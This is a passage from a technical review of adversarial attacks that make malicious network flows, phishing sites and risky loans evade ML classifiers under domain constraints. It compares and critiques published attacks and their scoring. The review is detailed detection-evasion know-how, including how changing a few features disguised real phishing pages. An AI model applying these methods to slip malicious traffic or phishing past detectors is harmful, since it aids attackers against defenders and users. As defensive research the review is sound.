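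Sheatsley and colleagues also tested whether altered flows transfer to other models. For each dataset, they trained five networks on separate parts of the training data, then tried the examples made for one network on the other four. The table gives the lowest and highest rates from the journal version of their paper. It also includes their second attack, the "sketch", which applies one fixed set of changes to every input.

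| Dataset | Saliency attack, same network | Saliency attack, other networks | Sketch, same network | Sketch, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 99–100% | 51–93% | 100% | 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 100% | 50–97% | 88–100% | 77–100% |
| MNIST | 99–100% | 2–53% | 24–42% | 9–54% |
| GTSRB | 94–99% | 0.5–3% | 27–44% | 2–29% |

On the network-traffic data, the saliency attack transferred between neural networks 73% of the time on average. It transferred less often to other kinds of model, with rates between 17% and 55% on NSL-KDD for logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The transfer rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that a second model also labels benign. These rates may overstate the attack's effect, because the second model may have labelled some of the same flows benign before the attack.

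Sheatsley and colleagues take the similar success rates on network data and images as evidence that constraints add no robustness. This is weak evidence, because the datasets also differ in number of inputs, model accuracy and class balance. A direct test would run the same attack on the same network data with and without the protocol rules. The success rate near 100% does show that any protection the rules gave these models was not enough to stop this attack.

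### One set of changes for every flow

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a model on many different inputs, so an attacker can prepare it once and reuse it. To look for one, Sheatsley and colleagues first took the changes that the saliency attack had made to each flow and applied them to all the others. A handful of these perturbations fooled the model on almost every flow.

They then counted how often the attack had raised or lowered each feature across all flows. This histogram hardly changed when they reshuffled the training data or altered the training settings, and the most successful universal changes consisted mostly of the histogram's most frequent entries. A sketch of size *n* is the *n* most frequent changes, each in its usual direction. Sketches of six changes fooled all five NSL-KDD networks on every flow. Three changes were sometimes enough to fool a network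 on more than 80% of the test inputs.

Sketches also transferred well to logistic regression and support vector machines, at 65% to 98% on NSL-KDD, but less well to decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, at 16% to 59%. The saliency attack stops as soon as one model's prediction changes, so its examples lie just across that model's boundary and may not cross another model's, whereas a sketch always makes all its changes. The paper describes no check of each flow after the sketch alters it, so a sketch that turns on a TCP service could leave a UDP flow in an impossible state.

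The histogram also helps explain why the models were fragile. In nearly all the adversarial examples, the attack had set the service to IRC, an internet chat system, and raised the number of operations on access-control files. Flows with these values are overwhelmingly benign in the training data, and the models had evidently learned to associate the values with benign traffic. Other work points to the same kind of weakness. D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues found that the destination port, which usually identifies the service, can alone separate benign from malicious traffic with 70% to 100% accuracy in ten datasets, including both used here. Anyone who can change that one value can easily fool a model that relies on it.

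### Freezing features at random

Sheatsley and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example for networks requires that the altered attack still work, but they did not replay any traffic to check this. They point out that whether a flood of requests overwhelms a server depends on the server, and that a modern network would behave differently from the one behind NSL-KDD. It is also hard to tell whether a probing attack has gathered anything useful.

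Sheatsley and colleagues tested indirectly whether adversarial examples would disappear if the attacker could not change the features that make the attack work. They froze random sets of features of every size, without trying to identify the ones the attack depends on, and measured how often the attack still succeeded.

For this experiment, the researchers trained a new model on the full NSL-KDD training set. They took the 100 test flows that the model classified correctly with the greatest confidence from each attack class, except remote-to-local, where the model had detected only 17 attacks. This gave 317 flows in total. They then froze between 1 and 41 features. For each number of frozen features, they tried every combination if there were no more than 1,500, and otherwise drew 1,500 at random, which gave 55,723 sets of frozen features.

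They report 17,664,191 adversarial examples. That number is exactly 55,723 × 317, so it counts every attempt, including those that failed.

The attack's success rate stayed high until only about 12 features were free, then fell to slightly below 50% with five. The experiment covered only 1,500 of the 749,398 possible sets of five, but choosing them at random adds an error of at most about 2.5 percentage points to the average, at 95% confidence.

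Sheatsley and colleagues infer that stricter constraints would have little effect on the attacker. Their results support this down to about 12 free features, but going from 12 to five removed roughly half of the attacker's successes.

### From random features to a real attacker's features

A real attacker controls a group of related features, such as the totals for sent packets and bytes, rather than a random sample. An average of almost 50% could mean that most sets of five features work on about half the flows. It could also mean that half the sets work on nearly all flows and the others on none, as in the linear example with a few strong weights. A defender therefore cannot tell from the average alone whether the particular features an attacker controls are dangerous.

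Some features also give the attacker more freedom than a count of features suggests. The service is one of 41 features, but it has more than 60 possible values, each with its own column, and an attacker who can change it can choose any of them. Alhajjar and colleagues keep the service, the protocol and the connection's status flag fixed because they argue that changing them would stop the traffic from working. About 33% of random sets of five features contain at least one of these three. Even if every attempt with those sets succeeded, nearly a quarter of the attempts with the remaining sets must have succeeded too, so the result doesn't depend entirely on changes to these three features.

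Sheatsley and colleagues argue, only in the journal version, that the fragility extends beyond a few skewed features, because the attack worked with so many different sets. A similar calculation supports this claim. About 77% of random sets of five contain neither of the two features that the attack had favoured, the service and the number of operations on access-control files. Even if every attempt with the other 23% succeeded, at least a third of the attempts without either feature must also have worked to produce the overall result.

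Both calculations assume that frozen features stayed fixed, which is uncertain for flows that began as UDP or ICMP. The experiment removed frozen features from the attack's search, but the repair step in the published algorithm can switch the protocol and set other columns to zero without checking whether they are frozen. If the code followed that algorithm, some attempts changed more than the five features allowed.

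Other parts of the design made the attack harder. The 317 flows were those the model classified most confidently, so ordinary malicious flows would probably have been easier to disguise. The saliency attack is also greedy, taking the change that looks best at each step, so it can miss a combination that works. Apart from the possible flaw in the repair step, the success rate is therefore more likely to understate than overstate how many flows an attacker could get misclassified by changing five random features.

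Freezing random features does not ensure that those flows would still work as attacks, a property that *SoK* (2023), a review of realistic attacks on intrusion detectors, calls *coherence*. A flood, for instance, needs many connections within a short time. The count of recent connections is among the five free features in 12% of random sets, and the adversarial attack may then lower it until the flow no longer belongs to a flood. A more informative experiment would freeze the features that each kind of network attack needs and leave the rest free.

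Alhajjar and colleagues came closer to this. On NSL-KDD they froze the protocol, service and flag columns, among others, and left 29 columns free. They allowed only increases in most of those, because a sender can add empty packets without harming an attack but may not be able to remove anything. Their most successful method against a neural network was a generative adversarial network, which trains one model to produce altered flows that another model classifies as benign. The detector classified 27% of the 12,828 malicious test flows as benign before the attack and 86% afterwards, so at least 81% of the flows it had originally caught escaped detection, although the attack did not use the detector's parameters.

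The same method raised the share of flows that escaped detection by gradient boosting, a type of tree ensemble, from 32% to 66%. Another method, particle swarm optimisation, made the flows easier for that ensemble to detect, and only 1% escaped. These results strengthen the case that freezing features does not reliably protect a neural network, even when researchers choose the frozen features for good reasons. But like the 2020 results, they come from editing rows of data.

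Turning such a row back into packets is difficult. The journal version calls doing this by hand "non-trivial (and intractable)" and proposes that attackers use the commercial generator behind UNSW-NB15, which can produce malicious traffic to a specification. Sheatsley and colleagues did not try this. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) adds that an outsider normally cannot see a detector's output, let alone its parameters. It concludes that the most practical attacks are those that need no queries, such as transfer from a substitute model. Transfer rates are more relevant to such an attacker than the near-perfect white-box rates, but the five-feature experiment did not measure transfer.

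Grini and colleagues later ran seven standard attacks on NSL-KDD and discarded the examples that broke the rules. Up to 80.3% of the examples from some attacks were invalid, and for most attacks the filter reduced the damage by between 52% and 99.8%. These results don't necessarily contradict the 2020 ones, because the attacks ignored the rules while searching, and filtering the results afterwards doesn't reveal how many valid alternatives they missed. The 2020 adaptive saliency attack repaired each flow as it went and succeeded almost every time. Grini and colleagues judge JSMA, the method it builds on, to be the most practical of the seven because it changes few features.

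The age of the data limits all these NSL-KDD results. The University of New Brunswick, which published the dataset, warns that it may not represent real networks perfectly, and Fraunhofer FKIE advises using it "with reservations, if at all". A detector trained on current traffic might rely on different features and have fewer shortcuts to exploit, so the figure of almost 50% for five features may not apply to it. The protocol rules may not apply either, since they are based only on combinations that appeared in traffic from 1998. The same group returned to that problem in 2021 with a richer method of learning constraints from data.

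## The 2021 experiments with constraints learned from data

A year after the five-feature experiment, three of the five researchers who ran it and three new colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak et al., 2021) reports that constraints make models more robust, in one case restoring 34 percentage points of accuracy that an attack had removed. The experiments used NSL-KDD again and added a dataset of phishing websites.

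The 2021 method learns its rules across all the features at once, so nobody has to choose a primary feature such as the protocol.

### Valiant's algorithm

The method comes from Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who worked on the theory of learning from examples. It starts with every rule that could hold and deletes each one that a real record breaks. The remaining rules are the learned constraints.

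Take two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, and a dataset with only two records, (no, no) and (yes, yes).

| Candidate rule | Broken by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ is yes, or x₂ is yes | (no, no) | deleted |
| x₁ is yes, or x₂ is no | neither record | kept |
| x₁ is no, or x₂ is yes | neither record | kept |
| x₁ is no, or x₂ is no | (yes, yes) | deleted |

Together, the two remaining rules require x₁ and x₂ to be equal, so an attacker may not submit (yes, no) or (no, yes).

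If a feature has more than two values, each rule gives a list of values for every feature, and a record satisfies the rule when at least one of its values is on the list for that feature. Suppose the data contain SSH and DNS over TCP, and DNS and NTP over UDP. The algorithm can then learn the rules "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP" and "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS". These rules forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, the two combinations missing from the data.

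The algorithm needs no examples of invalid records, which datasets rarely include. However, if the data contains even one malformed record, the algorithm discards every rule that record breaks.

### Why the loosest rules describe the strongest attacker

A set of rules is *sound* if every record that satisfies it is possible, and *complete* if every possible record satisfies it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an empty set of rules is complete and a set that rejects every record is sound.

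The length of the lists controls the balance between the two. Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with one feature that can be A, B, C or D and another that can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 16 combinations. The data contain only A4, B4, C4 and D1. With one value per list, the only remaining rule is "D or 4", which accepts seven combinations, including the unseen D2, D3 and D4. With two values per list, the rules accept five combinations. With three, they accept only the four in the data, so the algorithm has memorised the dataset.

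Longer lists never let the attacker do more. Suppose a rule rejects a record. If we add to each of the rule's lists one value that the record doesn't have, the new rule still rejects the record. The new rule is also easier to satisfy, so no real record breaks it and the algorithm keeps it too. Lists of one value therefore restrict the attacker least, and the researchers used them to test robustness against the strongest attacker they could describe with their method.

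In the SSH example, allowing only one value per list gives six candidate rules, such as "TCP or NTP". The four records break all six, so no rule would remain to forbid SSH over UDP.

The rules can also be too strict. When the researchers learned them from the training data alone, 401 of the 22,544 NSL-KDD test records and 14 phishing records broke at least one rule. These records are genuine, so a real attacker has some options that the rules exclude. For the main experiments, the researchers learned the rules from the full datasets, which removes these errors but not similar ones on future data.

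### Bins for continuous features

Valiant's algorithm works with discrete values, so the researchers divided continuous features into ranges, or bins, using OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance. A rule can then refer to "a URL length in the second bin".

The rules do not restrict changes within a bin. If URLs of 40 and 60 characters share a bin, an attacker can switch between those lengths without breaking any rule. Bins also make it hard to express a rule such as "a URL contains fewer digits than characters", which depends on exact numbers. But a tiny change that crosses the edge of a bin can turn a valid record into an invalid one.

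### How the solver repairs an invalid record

The attacks in the main experiments ignored the learned rules while searching. Afterwards, a solver called DPLL (Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland) tried to repair each invalid record:

1. For each feature, count how many rules its current value satisfies.
2. Free the fifth of the features with the lowest counts and hold the others fixed. With 10 or 11 features, this frees two.
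3. Try a value for one free feature and work out what it implies for the other. If this leads to a contradiction, go back and try another value.
4. Stop at the first combination that satisfies every rule, or report that there is none.

If the solver moves a continuous feature to another bin, it uses the edge of that bin nearest to the old value.

The solver repairs records without using the model, so it can undo the attack. In the example where x₁ must equal x₂, suppose the attacker starts from (no, no) and fools the model by changing x₁ to yes. The resulting record, (yes, no), breaks that rule. The solver could equally well repair it either by changing x₂ to yes, which might preserve the attack, or by changing x₁ back to no, which restores the original record.

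### An attack that moves one feature at a time

The researchers tested PGD and an attack of their own, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP). CSP ranks features in much the same way as the 2020 saliency attack and moves the top-ranked one:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + α · sign(Sᵢ)

Here *i* is the chosen feature, Sᵢ is its score and α is the step size. Unlike the 2020 attack, CSP takes many small steps and leaves the repair until the end.

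Attacks that change few features are more likely to satisfy these rules. When each list has one value, a rule is a template row that every valid record must match in at least one column. Changing one feature can break the rule only if that column was the record's sole match. PGD changes every feature at each step, so it can easily remove all the matches.

To keep the malicious behaviour intact, both attacks also kept each value within the range seen in the record's own class. For example, a flood of traffic had to keep its packet rate within the range seen in real floods. This is a reasonable substitute for replaying the traffic, but it checks each column separately, so a row can stay within every range without describing a working attack.

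### The results

The number of candidate rules is the product of the number of values each feature can take. Even 41 yes-or-no features would give more than two trillion rules, so the researchers cut NSL-KDD to 11 features and the phishing data to 10. Accuracy on NSL-KDD fell from 77% to 70%, while accuracy on the phishing data stayed above 94%. The phishing data cover 5,000 phishing sites and 5,000 legitimate ones, with features such as URL length and the share of links that lead to other sites.

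The algorithm kept 5,330 of about 10,000 candidate rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 of about 8,400 for phishing. Some of the NSL-KDD rules match expert knowledge, such as the rule that a flow must contain zero bytes if the server rejects the connection. Others describe regularities in the dataset's traffic. For example, a pattern of failed connections spread over many destinations occurs almost only in probing attacks. An attacker could break such a rule without violating any network protocol.

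On both datasets, when PGD took more than ten steps of size 0.01, at least 60% of its examples violated the constraints, and the share reached 82%. After ten steps of CSP, at most 10% of examples violated them.

Repairing the adversarial examples widened the gap between PGD and CSP. The solver could not fix about 40% of PGD's phishing examples, but it fixed nearly all of CSP's. On the phishing data, the model's accuracy was up to 34 percentage points higher against repaired PGD examples than against PGD examples made without the constraints. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constrained domains are inherently more robust and that earlier work had probably overestimated the threat.

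### How much of the gain comes from the scoring

An example that stayed invalid after the repair counted as correctly classified. This makes sense if a system rejects invalid records, but it also raises the model's measured accuracy when the solver fails to repair an example that could have fooled the model. The solver could change only two features, chosen by a rule of thumb, so its failure doesn't prove that no valid adversarial example existed.

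This scoring rule could account for about 40 points of the phishing model's measured accuracy, because roughly 40% of the examples could not be repaired. The total gain was 34 points, so the rule could explain all of that gain if both figures refer to the same number of steps.

The reading of the 2021 results in *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It reports that 60% of PGD's phishing examples were valid after repair, and that 60% were both valid and misclassified. If so, every repaired example still fooled the model, and the model's correct answers were all on examples that the solver had failed to repair. With fewer steps, the solver repaired most examples and the model classified many of them correctly. Repairs that undid the attack may explain that part of the gain, which doesn't come from the scoring.

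On NSL-KDD, as PGD took more steps, more of its examples became impossible to repair, and the model's measured accuracy rose. This rise shows that the attack was getting worse, since extra steps can't hurt a perfect attacker, who could always keep an earlier, valid example.

The scoring can even count mistakes the model makes without an attack as correct answers. The NSL-KDD model misclassified about 30% of unaltered records. If PGD turned one of these into an invalid record that couldn't be repaired, the scoring counted it as correctly classified, although the attacker could have caused a misclassification by submitting the original.

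These problems affect CSP's results less, because the solver repaired nearly all of its examples. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that 60% of them were valid and misclassified on the phishing data. The other 40% may have failed because CSP changes only one feature by 0.01 at each step, because of the rules, or both.

### The same rules under a stronger attack

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the 2021 conclusion directly. They used the same ten phishing features and learned rules in the same form, again with one value per list. Their attack, CaFA, starts with a version of PGD adapted to tables. It scales each step to the feature's range, rounds integer features to whole numbers and switches categorical features from one category to another. It then freezes the least useful features one by one to change as few as possible. Finally, a solver repairs the result to satisfy the rules, freeing as few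 features as possible, up to half of them.

The table shows the results on the phishing data. The first three rows are for attacks on the same network under the same rules, and the last two give the 2021 results as Ben-Tov and colleagues report them.

| Attack | Valid before repair | Valid after repair | Valid and misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 PGD, rebuilt | 2.8% | 89.4% | 32.4% |
| PGD, tuned | 3.3% | 100% | 67.1% |
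| CaFA | 77.7% | 100% | 87.6% |
| 2021 PGD, as reported | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| 2021 CSP, as reported | 80% | 100% | 60% |

Under the 2021 scoring rule, the network's robust accuracy would be about 68% against the rebuilt PGD and 12% against CaFA. The model and the rules were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the attacks. CaFA lowered accuracy more even though its gradient stage could move numerical features by only a thirtieth of their range, while 35 steps of the 2021 PGD could move them by about a third.

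The comparison with the last two rows is less exact because Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked a larger network, used a different binning method, and had to rebuild PGD, since no public code existed for the 2021 attacks. Their version did worse than the original, so it may not be a faithful copy. Even so, CaFA's success makes it hard to attribute the 34 points to protection from the rules themselves.

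The learned Valiant rules were also weak. Ben-Tov and colleagues altered genuine records of a bank's marketing calls to break rules known to hold, such as that a client the bank had never called before has no result from an earlier call. The Valiant rules accepted 99.1% of the genuine records but detected only 7.9% of the altered ones. The researchers therefore also learned denial constraints, a type of rule from database research that forbids certain combinations of comparisons between records. These detected 75.1% of the altered records.

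Under these stricter rules, CaFA's success rate fell from 87.6% to 58.5% on the phishing data, from 87.8% to 27.3% on the bank data, and from 83.2% to 32.4% on census records used to predict income. These results support the 2021 conclusion better than the 2021 experiments did, because a strong attack succeeded much less often when the rules were closer to reality. But the denial constraints also rejected between 5% and 15% of genuine test records, so some of the changes they forbade may have been possible. CaFA may also have missed successful changes that the rules allowed.

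Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried to make the changes on 11 real phishing sites, editing the web pages and addresses by hand. They got up to about 55% of the sites past their detector. On one site, they only had to lengthen the address by one character, use one fewer digit and insert an email function into code that never runs. The page looked the same and still worked. Using the denial constraints didn't increase the share of sites they could alter successfully. Changing few features helped more, because it left fewer relationships between features to disturb.

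### Why the 2020 and 2021 results disagree

The two experiments on NSL-KDD differ in almost every part of the design.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 41 | 11 |
| Rules | which columns each protocol permits | 5,330 rules across all features |
| When the attack applies the rules | after every change | once, at the end |
| What the repair can change | the protocol and every column it rules out | two features |
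| Other limits in the main experiment | none on which features can change | values stay within the range of their class |
| Attacker's aim | make a detected malicious flow look benign | cause any wrong label |
| Records that stay invalid | none, because the repair always finishes | count as correctly classified |

The choice of features may matter most. The 11 features used in 2021 leave out the two that Sheatsley's 2020 attack favoured, the service and the number of operations on access-control files, so the later model couldn't learn to use them as shortcuts. They also leave out the protocol, so none of the 2020 rules could apply to the 2021 data. The two papers therefore tested entirely different constraints, although both describe them as constraints on network traffic.

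The range limit could also have blocked the changes that the 2020 attack tended to make. Values found overwhelmingly in benign training examples may lie outside the range of some malicious classes. The 2021 attacker, unlike the 2020 attacker, couldn't use such values for those classes.

Timing matters because the 2020 attack could respond to the rules as it went, so later changes could make up for any harm a repair did. The 2021 attacks could not do this. In early tests, Sheatsley and colleagues enforced the learned rules at every step, but found that the rules sometimes confined the search to "archipelagos", small, separate regions of valid records around an input. Steps of 0.01 can't cross the gaps between these regions, but the large jumps of the 2020 repair can, for instance when it turns a UDP flow into a TCP flow. The result therefore shows that small steps work poorly under such rules,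 but it doesn't rule out adversarial examples in the other regions.

In the 2021 experiments, an attack succeeded if it caused any wrong label, even if the model mistook one kind of malicious traffic for another. That is easier than making malicious traffic look benign, so this difference should have made the 2021 models look less robust. The differences in features, attacks and scoring must have more than offset this effect.

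In January 2022, two months after presenting the 2021 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues published the journal version, which stood by the 2020 conclusion for networks. The two conclusions can't both hold for NSL-KDD in general, but the results are compatible. The 2020 attack shows that a fragile model was still easy to fool under the protocol rules. The 2021 results show that standard PGD usually breaks the learned rules and that a limited repair often fails to fix the violations.

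### Rejecting records that break the rules

The learned rules can also serve as a defence. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that a system could check records against the rules and discard any that break them, and suggest that network operators use violations to flag traffic for closer inspection.

This filter would stop most PGD examples but far fewer examples from attacks that change only a few features. It would miss about 90% of CSP's examples after ten steps, even if they weren't repaired to fit the rules. On the phishing data, 78% of CaFA's examples satisfied the rules and fooled the model before CaFA had used the rules. The filter would catch no examples from an attacker who knows the rules and repairs each record to fit them.

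It would also reject legitimate traffic. The 401 rejected NSL-KDD test records are just under 2% of the set. At that rate, a network with a million flows a day would have almost 18,000 to inspect or discard even with no adversarial attack. Sheatsley and colleagues see a rising number of violations as a useful sign that the traffic has changed and the rules are out of date. An outdated rule is easy to remove, because the operator can delete it when any new record breaks it. Restoring a rule that was deleted because old records broke it is harder, because the operator must either learn all the rules again or keep a list of the records that broke each one.

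## Credit scoring and botnet data: attacks that satisfy the rules between features

The 2021 attacks ignored the learned rules while searching, then used a solver to repair the finished examples. Other researchers built the rules into the search. They worked mainly with loan records and with traffic from a botnet, a network of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) defines the problem as finding the change δ with the smallest L2 norm such that the model misclassifies *x* + δ and every rule gⱼ(*x* + δ) ≤ bⱼ holds. PGD and a standard solver often fail to find such a change even when one exists.

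### FENCE: changing dependent features together

In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) first ran the Carlini–Wagner image attack on a detector of malicious web domains. It fooled the detector 98% of the time at an L2 distance of 20, but the records it produced were impossible. In one record, only one computer had contacted the domain, so the total number of connections and the average per computer had to be equal. The attack raised the total from 15 to 233.56 and the average to 59.94. The paper's corrected version has an average of 233.56, which matches the total but still gives the computer a fractional number of connections.

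Their own attack, FENCE, divides the features into families that have to change together. It then works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient for every free feature and choose the feature with the largest one.
2. If that feature belongs to a family, change the family's main feature, such as the number of packets sent.
3. Recalculate the other features in the family, such as total bytes and the smallest and largest connection.
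4. If the record is now outside the L2 budget, halve the change and try again.
5. Stop if the model labels the record benign. Otherwise, repeat with the features not yet used.

The record therefore obeys the encoded rules after every step, and each new gradient takes the recalculated features into account.

Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on CTU-13, a dataset of botnet traffic captured at a Czech university. They summarised each minute of a computer's traffic in 756 features, grouped by port. The attacker could change 432 of these, and only by adding traffic, so that the botnet kept working. FENCE fooled a neural network on 99% of the malicious records at an L2 distance of 16, while two attacks that chose features at random did poorly.

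The detector failed suddenly as the attack's L2 budget grew. Without an attack, it gave a malicious record a higher risk score than a benign one 98% of the time. This figure was still 93% at a budget of 8, but fell to 77% at 10 and 12% at 12. A test that stopped at 8 would have made the detector look robust.

In one successful example, the attacker added 12 connections on port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic. The log entry for one shows 87 packets and 112,404 bytes over about seven minutes. That is unusually large, since the median connection in the training data sent 415 bytes and 95% sent less than about 51,000. Chernikova and Oprea consider it very little traffic because the average connection sent about 151,000 bytes, but a few enormous connections raise that average. An attacker could easily produce the added connection, but a network operator might notice it.

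They also attacked a simpler detector that classified single connections, where the attacker could change only three features: packets sent, bytes sent and duration. FENCE succeeded every time at an L2 distance of 2, and random changes succeeded 73% of the time. This detector was much less accurate than the other one, but the result shows that changing three features can be enough if the model relies on them.

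### Turning a loan rule into a penalty

A practical drawback of FENCE is that someone has to define the families and program their updates for each new application. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) wanted an attack that needs only a list of rules. Their software translates each rule into a penalty that is zero when a record obeys the rule and grows as the record gets further from obeying it.

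| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| *a* equals *b* | the difference between *a* and *b* |
| *a* is at most *b* | the amount by which *a* exceeds *b*, or zero |
| *a* is one of several listed values | the distance to the nearest listed value |
| rule A and rule B | the sum of their penalties |
| rule A or rule B | the smaller of their penalties |

Their credit data come from Lending Club, an American lender. One of the rules is the formula for a monthly instalment *I*:

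I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

Here *L* is the amount of the loan, *R* the monthly interest rate and *T* the number of months. A loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14 dollars. Suppose an attack lowers the loan to 9,000 dollars to make it look safer but leaves the instalment unchanged. The formula now gives an instalment of 298.93 dollars, so the penalty is 332.14 − 298.93 = 33.21.

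Constrained PGD, or C-PGD, subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD tries to increase:

loss(x + δ) − Σ penalty(x + δ)

Each step is therefore meant to make both the model's prediction worse and the record more valid, but these aims can conflict. In the example, the attack can remove the penalty by lowering the instalment, which keeps the smaller loan, or by raising the loan back to 10,000 dollars, which undoes the change. The penalty alone doesn't determine which of these happens.

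Rules that allow only certain values cause another difficulty. Suppose a lender offers terms of 36 or 60 months. The penalty rises from 0 at 36 months to 12 at 48, then falls back to 0 at 60. An attack that moves from 36 to 60 in small steps has to increase the penalty first, and the penalty's gradient pushes it back toward 36 until it passes 48. C-PGD has a separate repair function for rules whose penalties the gradient can't handle.

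### Constrained PGD and evolutionary search

Simonetto and colleagues tested C-PGD on two neural networks. The first predicted which Lending Club borrowers would fail to repay, and the attack tried to make 4,000 risky loans look safe. This model was weak, giving an unpaid loan a higher risk score than a repaid one only 72% of the time. The attack had to keep 19 features fixed and satisfy 10 relationships between features. The second network detected botnet traffic from the same 756 features that Chernikova and Oprea had used. For this network, the attack had to keep 324 features fixed and satisfy 360 relationships.

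The table gives their 2021 results as percentages of the attacked records. "Valid" means that the attack found an altered record that obeyed the rules and stayed within the budget. The last column for each dataset shows how often the attack found a single altered record that was both valid and misclassified.

| Attack | Credit: valid | Credit: misclassified | Credit: both | Botnet: valid | Botnet: misclassified | Botnet: both |
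|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then a solver | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.9 | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The fourth attack, MoEvA2, fooled the botnet detector on every record while satisfying all 360 rules. None of the first three attacks produced a valid record that fooled it, so testing with those alone would have suggested that the rules protected the detector completely. PGD fooled it every time, but always with invalid records. The solver made all of those records valid, but the detector then classified them all correctly. C-PGD failed because the rules added many terms to its objective, and the gradients of those terms often pointed in different or opposite directions.

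MoEvA2 is an evolutionary search. It keeps a population of candidate records and improves them over many generations:

1. Fill the population with copies of the original record, which already obeys the rules.
2. Create new candidates by combining the values of two existing ones.
3. Change some of the free features at random, keeping each within its own permitted range.
4. Score every candidate on the probability the model gives to the "malicious" or "risky" class, the distance from the original, and the total penalty.
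5. Keep the candidates that offer the best trade-offs between the three scores, and start again from step 2.

C-PGD adds its objectives together and follows a single search path, so it can get stuck when they conflict. MoEvA2 keeps the three scores separate, so it can retain both an invalid record that the model misclassifies and a valid one that it classifies correctly, and later combine them. It also needs only the model's output probabilities, so it works on random forests, a type of tree ensemble.

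The forests were more robust than the neural networks. MoEvA2 succeeded on 41.5% of the loans and 5.4% of the botnet records against the forests, compared with 97.5% and 100% against the networks. It also succeeded on 39.3% of records against a forest that detects malware and 31.9% against one that detects phishing. The loan and botnet rules were the same for both kinds of model, so they can't explain the difference.

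The credit attack succeeded on 97.5% of the loans despite a small L2 budget. With features scaled from 0 to 1, it could move a record by a distance of at most 0.2. Changing a yes-or-no feature moves a record by 1, so the attack could change only numerical features.

MoEvA2 needs many generations to succeed, however. Against the botnet-detection network, it succeeded on 12.9% of records after 100 generations, 99.5% after 500 and all of them after 1,000. The network seemed robust at 100 generations only because the search stopped too early.

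### CAPGD and CAA

Evolutionary search is slow because it has to query the model for every candidate. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) therefore returned to gradient-based attacks and tried to find out why C-PGD had done so badly. They suspected four causes: its step sizes shrank on a fixed schedule, it didn't react when progress stalled, it didn't check between steps whether the record was valid, and it always started from the original record.

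Their new attack, CAPGD, makes a change for each of these:

- **Step size.** CAPGD starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when the objective stops improving. It also carries part of each step's direction over into the next.
- **Repair.** If a rule defines one feature by a formula, CAPGD recalculates that feature after every step. In the loan example, it would lower the instalment to 298.93 dollars and so keep the smaller loan.
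- **Starting point.** CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case the first run gets stuck among invalid records.

Removing these parts one at a time showed where each mattered. Without adaptive steps, the attack was much weaker on hospital data, where one network's robust accuracy rose from 10.2% to 42.3%. Removing the repair made a difference only on the credit data, where the robust accuracy of the same type of network rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. This is probably because the credit rules include formulas, such as the one for instalments. Many of the phishing rules are inequalities, such as the rule that a host name can't be longer than the full address, which the repair does not act on.

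CAPGD and MoEvA2 succeeded on different records. Across all the tests, CAPGD fooled the model on 477 records where MoEvA2 and a third attack, a graph search called BF\*, both failed. MoEvA2 fooled it on 953 where the other two failed. Simonetto and colleagues combined CAPGD and MoEvA2 in the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which runs CAPGD first and uses MoEvA2 only on the records where CAPGD fails. This order made CAA up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone, and on one credit model it took 10 seconds instead of 50.

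The next table summarises their 2024 results on four datasets, each with five types of neural network. It gives robust accuracy in per cent for the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing sites or risky loans. The first five columns of figures are averages over the five networks, and the last shows the lowest and highest robust accuracy under CAA. The L2 budget was 0.5, and MoEvA2 ran for 100 generations.

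| Dataset | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | CAA, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 93.4 | 91.4 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 8.9–58.0 |
| Lending Club loans | 67.7 | 67.7 | 18.3 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 0.0–53.6 |
| Botnet traffic | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 0.0–95.3 |
| Intensive-care survival | 76.5 | 75.5 | 47.3 | 53.8 | 45.2 | 5.3–63.8 |

When attacked with C-PGD, the models on all four datasets seem almost perfectly protected. The comparison is somewhat unfair to C-PGD, though, because it ran for only 10 steps, while the 2021 experiments used 1,000. With 10 steps, the published schedule divides the step size by ten at each step. If the step size is the distance moved, the steps together cover only about 11% of the budget. But more steps would probably not have closed the gap, since C-PGD's success rate on loans in 2021 was only 10.8% even after 2,000 steps.

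CAA isn't a perfect attack either. On the credit data, increasing its budget from 1 to 5 raised the robust accuracy of one network, TabTransformer, from 2.2% to 7.1%, and that of another, STG, from 38.5% to 48.9%. A larger budget can't make a perfect attack less successful, so CAA must have missed changes with the larger budget that it had found with the smaller one. A better attack could therefore lower the robust accuracies in the table.

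### Same rules, different models

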